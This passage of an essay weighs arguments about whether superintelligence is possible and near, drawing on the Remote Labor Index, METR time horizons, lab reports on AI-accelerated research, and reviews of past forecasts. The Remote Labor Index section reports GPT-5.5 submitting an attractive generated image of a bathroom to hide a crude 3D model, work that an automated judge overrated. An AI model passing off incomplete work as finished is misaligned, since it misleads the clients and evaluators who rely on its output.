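In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction generalises from many cases. Abduction is a guess at the best explanation, as when someone finds the street wet on a sunny morning and suspects a burst pipe. Larson argues that early AI programs used deduction and that machine learning uses induction, but that general intelligence needs abduction, which nobody knows how to program. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that Larson also thinks researchers are neglecting this hard problem in favour of practical applications.

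Nobody knows how to program a good conversation either, but language models learned to hold one from examples. The lack of a theory of abduction therefore doesn't show that a trained system can't do it. Programmers use abduction whenever they work out why software has failed, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 finds root causes that its earlier models missed. Larson could reply that software faults resemble faults in the training data, and that the proper test is an unprecedented situation. That reply concerns how far the ability extends, which researchers can test. Larson mainly argued against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, and he left open whether it is possible.

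Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible. They say that building it requires a mathematical model that can reproduce what the human mind does. But the mind is a complex system, whose parts keep changing and whose behaviour depends on its surroundings, and they argue that nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of such a system.

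The argument's first step is the weak one, because AlphaZero beats grandmasters without any model of a grandmaster's mind. A few months before the release of ChatGPT, Landgrebe and Smith also concluded that machines would not master human language. Their argument, like Dreyfus's remarks about "digital computers", works better against programs that people write rule by rule. They are right that some systems are very hard to predict, but this limits people too. Though weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, their computers still predict the weather far better than anyone looking at the sky.

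Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a stronger argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove mathematically that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow so quickly as situations become more complex that no realistic amount would be enough.

In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer must find a program of limited size that gives a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. Even a modest probability of finding one counts as success.

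The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees examples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some small program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver knows that one of the two is true. An earlier theorem had shown that this puzzle is intractable.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat chance, the labels must be predictable, and if none did after enough attempts, they almost certainly aren't. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call current systems "decoys".

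Guerzhoy found the gap in this argument. The proof requires a method that can learn any pattern a computer can generate quickly, since the puzzle might contain any of them, but Dr Ingenia only needs a method that can learn human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players mostly make legal moves, for example), and the proof doesn't show that it is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

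To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same reasoning then implies that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake resembles the misuse of the no free lunch theorem, because both apply a fact about all possible patterns to the particular ones we care about.

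Guerzhoy also considers repairing the argument by pointing out that people can follow almost any procedure, including encryption, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable. But a person encrypting a long message works it out on paper, and a machine given the intermediate steps has a much easier task. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, the machine will fail, but so would any human who had to guess the result.

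None of this proves that machines can learn to behave like humans, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something can be possible in principle and hopeless in practice, so anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable needs more than the idea that the brain is a kind of computer. But even a repaired proof would leave the question of superintelligence open, because it concerns machines that behave like people. A program whose moves were better than any human's would fail Dr Ingenia's test for that reason.

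### Intelligence, power and being superhuman

Finally, Kelly claims that thinking alone doesn't produce progress. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism". No amount of reading will reveal how cells age, because nobody has done the necessary experiments, and those can't run faster than the cells themselves. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider.

Slow experiments matter more for some definitions of superintelligence than for others. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition by exceeding us in every kind of thinking, even if it had to wait years for the result of an experiment. Genewein and colleagues' standard would be harder to meet wherever experiments are slow, because it sets a time limit. A better thinker could choose more informative experiments and run more of them at once, but it would still have to wait for patients to age.

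In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that power is what matters for AI's effects on the world. Humans today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, and people can decide how much access to give it.

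They also doubt that machines will greatly outperform people in many real-world tasks. They think chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much there. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, since chance and human stubbornness limit what anyone can achieve. These predictions are useful because AI's performance on specific tasks could prove them wrong.

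Intelligence and power are different. A brilliant prisoner has less power than a mediocre general. But intelligence can help an agent gain power by earning money, finding weaknesses in security and winning people's trust. People also have commercial reasons to hand power to AI. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2's ability to work for days and to coordinate more than a thousand other AI agents, which is useful only to customers who let it act. Superintelligence might not bring power automatically, but preventing it from doing so would take continued effort.

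The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Vallor argues that the label encourages people to forget what they value about being human.

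Vallor is right to object to the word "superhuman" if it means more than human in every respect. A chess program can beat a person without having a richer life. But superintelligence is usually defined by performance alone, so this objection doesn't make it less likely. The objection matters more for deciding which tasks to include in the definition. If comforting a grieving friend counts as cognitive work, it should be included, but it is far from obvious how to score a machine at it, or whether comfort from something that felt nothing would be worth as much.

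### The Remote Labor Index

Most of these arguments predate current models, and we now have better evidence about how broad one system's abilities can be. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, most of them real jobs from the online marketplace Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, music production and data analysis. On average, they took the original professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

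For each project, an AI agent gets the client's brief and the same files as the professional. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5%. The failures were often crude. About 18% of the AI submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete (for example, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one). The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data work.

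By July 2026, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain came from giving each agent a computer with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

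The rise counts against the strong form of Kelly's second claim. Hardly any individual could design a ring, edit a soundtrack, draw a floor plan and build a web application to a professional standard, but a single general model now meets that standard on about two projects in five. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the projects private, so developers can't train on the answers to those. But the automation rate, like Hendrycks and colleagues' overall AGI scores, could hide large gaps between kinds of work.

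Kelly's first claim has held up better. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken humans longer. They took minutes to finish coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Tasks evidently don't fall on a single scale of difficulty that people and machines share.

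His worry about cost also had some support as late as July. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent its full budget on every project, the cost per successful project, including spending on failures, would have been about $950, more than the professionals charged on average. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would work out to about $360 per successful project, excluding the cost of checking the results.

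Checking matters because a project can look finished when it isn't. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tested put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.3%.

Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. Each comparison was with a specialist, so this doesn't show that it is less capable than an average person, but superintelligence requires more than matching specialists. Even a score of 100% on the index would mean only that a machine had equalled working freelancers on projects that one person can finish alone. The index leaves out tutoring, managing a team and any other work that depends on dealing with people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2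 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

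## Will AI progress accelerate or level off?

Even the best current models fail to match a professional on most freelance projects, so forecasts of superintelligence depend on further progress. Some proponents expect present trends to continue long enough to produce it. Others expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that progress gets faster as the systems get better. Sceptics reply that trends level off and that research gets harder the longer it goes on.

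### Good's intelligence explosion

Most versions of the self-improvement argument descend from Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines. He reasoned roughly as follows:

- An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
- Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
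- So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow once machines can design better machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose one machine designs another that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better again, then 12.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than 2.4 times as good as the first.

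In another respect, Good required more than the argument needs. AI can speed up its own development once it is useful for designing AI, and that could happen long before it surpasses everyone at everything. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose that each doubling of the total research effort so far doubles AI capability r times, where capability is how much research an AI system can do in a month. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, improvements in AI increase the research effort, which improves AI further.

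If r is 2, doubling capability takes 1.41 times the total effort. The improved AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last (1.41/2). If r is 0.5, doubling capability takes four times the total effort, so the next doubling takes twice as long (4/2), even though the AI again works twice as fast. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

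| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With r at 2, the doubling times add up to less than 41 months however many doublings we count, so the formula gives infinite capability within three and a half years. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but capability could grow a great deal first. With r at 0.5, progress never stops but keeps slowing, and the fourth doubling doesn't arrive until year fifteen. The dividing line is r = 1, where growth is exponential.

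The model leaves out bottlenecks. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people still did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Experiments also need computing power, and even a clever program can't build a chip factory overnight. But the model also leaves out investment. If investors keep paying for more chips and researchers, capability can keep growing exponentially even if the feedback loop is weak, with r below 1.

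### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort in the United States with its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but the economy wasn't growing any faster. They concluded that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

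In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) cites diminishing returns like these to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this would require very fast growth for a long time, and that defenders of the idea haven't given enough evidence to expect such growth.

Falling research productivity doesn't imply that r, the number of times a measure of progress doubles for each doubling of research effort, is below 1. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. That makes r about 5 for chips, even though research productivity fell 18-fold. For the economy as a whole, research effort doubled about four and a half times while productivity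 doubled roughly twice, so r is below 0.5. Nobody has a reliable figure for AI research.

Thorstad could answer that an increase in transistors is not the same as an increase in intelligence. Bostrom had suggested that the intelligence of AI systems was doubling every 18 months, roughly in step with hardware. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that the past fifty years of hardware improvements brought diminishing gains in intelligence. The scaling law for language models fits that pattern, since halving the avoidable error takes about a hundred times the computation.

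But whether gains are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure them. If a chess program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating rises linearly, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. This undermines both Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows slowly and the enthusiast's claim that it grows exponentially. The r model partly avoids the problem by measuring capability by the amount of research done, although people would still have to agree on how to count research.

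### Kurzweil's cascade and Modis's ceiling

Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off. As Fisher and Severini explain, he thinks a new technology then takes over and improves faster, so the "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth. For example, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced transistors. Modis replies that the cascade must itself be part of a larger S-curve, because nothing grows exponentially forever.

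The usual formula for an S-curve is:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, g is the early growth rate, and m is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, the curve almost coincides with the exponential K·e^(g(t − m)). The S-curve divided by that exponential is exactly 1 − y/K, so the S-curve is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, only 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at 50%.

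Few measurements of AI progress are accurate to within 10%, so someone with data from only the first tenth of a growth curve can't tell whether capability has tenfold growth left or a millionfold. A good fit to past data is therefore equally weak support for Kurzweil's exponential and for any particular ceiling Modis might propose.

Modis has made this mistake himself. He fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and predicted a ceiling of 72% of the population, which internet use later passed. Forecasting internet use was easier than forecasting AI, because internet use can't exceed 100%. Nobody knows the limit for machine intelligence, and his curves can't yet show whether it lies above or below human intelligence.

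### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurement of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

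A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

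The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that rate continued, models would reach a longer horizon of H hours in 3.6 × log2(H/27) months. The table also shows the wait if horizons doubled every seven months, METR's earlier estimate.

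| Length of task | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months | 81 months |

The top row is a modest extrapolation, to roughly September 2027. The bottom row extends the trend about 3,000-fold beyond anything METR has measured, and it isn't clear what a single forty-year software task would be.

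The forecast dates depend more on how fast time horizons grow than on their exact current length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. If those times were wrong by as much as individual testers differ, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short, but the dates in the table would move by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

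A separate test, based on machine-learning problems, gives a similar rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that time horizons doubled about every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR considered fitting an S-curve to its own data but saw no sign of a slowdown. It adds that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in them lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

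The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. The index rises in a nearly straight line while time horizons double, although both describe the same models, which is Lewis's problem again. The index helps show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but a one-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the work a model can do.

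### What could break the trend

The fast growth may be partly temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written when METR updated its estimates early in 2026, found that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computation they spent on reinforcement learning from a small base, but once it made up a sizeable share of the total, it could grow only about as fast as their budgets. METR still found growth of about tenfold a year in November, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. If it comes, it will look like one of Kurzweil's S-curves levelling off, and the question will be whether developers have another S-curve to follow it.

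Equal multiples on METR's scale may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The AIs found 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive. It affects the current trend less, because the best models had passed that range by March 2025, and beyond it difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length.

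A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports how models did on other METR tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning gets little feedback on work like this because no program can mark it.

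Data from inside the AI companies shows a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That rate would put their 50% horizon at two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

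The gap is much wider if the agents have to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' data with horizons at an 80% success rate, which he estimated from the Epoch index. He estimated 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

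Naam wrongly claimed in an earlier decade that researchers were building only specialised systems, but he has a good point here. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can replace an employee for three days. The size of the gap between test results and performance at work is less certain. METR checks that its tasks can be done, whereas people at work ask for things that turn out to be unclear or impossible. If one request in five were impossible, even a superintelligence would have no 80% horizon.

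### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind looked for the feedback loop in its own work and found little evidence of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of the company's production code by October, but that DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and investment.

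A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. AI could have become more useful in the meantime, or it could have sped up some of the work without raising the index. Either way, the October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements.

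The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

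The public case for acceleration warrants caution. Much of it depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself considers ideal.

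*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes something between acceleration and leveling off. It reports that OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments with the help of AI agents. OpenAI didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

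Proponents see these findings as the start of an intelligence explosion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would most need to judge these claims.

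A doubling of speed could be the early stage of an explosion, or it could happen because AI took over the easiest half of the work and then got stuck on the rest. Researchers therefore can't determine the model's r from one speed-up. They need to see whether better AI systems produce further speed-ups of the same size or larger, and the METR estimate covers too short a period to show that.

People who follow the evidence closely disagree about how to read it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate he hosted two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance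 that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's numbers show how far the argument has moved. He was among the more cautious participants in that debate, yet he put the chance of an explosion within just over two years at one in five.

### Newport's charge

Newport had the AI companies' plans in mind when he dismissed self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s, linking to Good's paper to show its age. He also called the idea a rhetorical crutch that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

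Newport is right about the idea's age, and his complaint about details was fair to Good, who had no way to measure how much a machine helped to design the next one. It is much less fair now. OpenAI had published its account of agents in its research four days before Newport's essay, and findings from DeepMind and Anthropic followed within two months. Their results conflict, and one study found no significant effect, which suggests that researchers are testing the idea rather than just repeating it.

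Newport's claim about what is missing has held up better. He thinks superintelligence is many key innovations away, and that the companies avoid this problem by assuming their models will make the discoveries. So far, AI has mostly sped up coding and experiments that people have chosen. In METR's tests, it was weakest at the kind of judgement that finding a new approach seems to need. The mathematical proofs show that models can produce new ideas when a computer can check them, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction is worthwhile. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so this part of Newport's argument can be tested then.

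## Have recent forecasts been too bold or too cautious?

Nobody can judge OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher until 2028, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. People who answered surveys about AI mostly expected less progress than there was, while those who made the best-known public predictions mostly expected too much too soon.

Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened, and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had been too cautious. When he wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

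| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
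| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Todd had not expected a score of 97% until 2030, and he was more optimistic than most.

He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the early scores. A score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, but someone who sees the first step as a gain of two points will expect 6% next.

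Todd chose which forecasts to review and had already argued publicly that AGI might be close, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he also reports a forecast of his own that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026.

### Scoring a probability

It is easy to see how far a forecast of 32% on a benchmark missed. A probability is harder to mark, because an event with a 7% chance does sometimes happen. Forecasters often use the Brier score:

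Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so if the proof that Alpöge found with Claude counts, his forecast scores (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. If the deadline had passed without a solution, it would have scored 0.005. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 in either case.

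Under this formula, forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 7% can expect an average score of about 0.065 for saying 7%, 0.07 for rounding down to zero, and 0.25 for saying 50%.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions with verdicts, includes Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36, much better than Todd's 0.86. But McLau's question had an earlier deadline and covered only one family of models. A fair comparison of forecasters who answered different questions has to adjust for how hard the questions were, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* does.

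### The tournament and the expert panel

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled three years later. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

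The superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Members of both groups typically failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

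In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), that survey ran in August and September 2025, about fourteen months before the Riemann proof.

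The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of AGI from a survey in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

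The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which is easy to miss. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The question was also about what the panel would agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how *Introducing LEAP* had reported a 23% figure for a scenario of rapid progress, which came from a question with similar wording.

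A shorter-term forecast from the same survey has proved too cautious. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take people three to three and a half hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel made this forecast even as it was becoming more optimistic. Superforecasters who had also answered the first survey, nine months earlier, had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had.

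### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. An early result doesn't by itself refute a median forecast, since half the probability lies before the median date, but few people who say 2054 seriously expect 2026.

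This was also true of the earlier surveys. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked their forecasts for 32 milestones, such as writing a good school essay or folding laundry. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did remarkably well. Of the milestones that could be scored when he wrote, six had come earlier than predicted, six had come later or had not yet happened, and only one fell outside the range that the researchers were 90% sure of.

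AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly different group of researchers in the summer of 2022. This time, nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, but Alexander's judges thought one had existed since 2019.

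Alexander suspects that the researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. Someone who always says "in about six years" will be right once, when the event really is six years away. The 2016 forecasts may therefore have been accurate partly by luck.

Forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by 2023 the median for tasks had moved up to 2047. People whose answers shift by 77 years when the wording changes probably have no settled view, and averaging their answers doesn't produce one.

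### The enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely and expect advanced AI soon were better at predicting the next year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

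| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
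| Revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement.

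Revenue was the biggest surprise. The respondents were among the most optimistic people about AI's near future, yet they expected little more than half of the actual revenue. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was a few months out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, and growth at the top of the range many respondents had in mind, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

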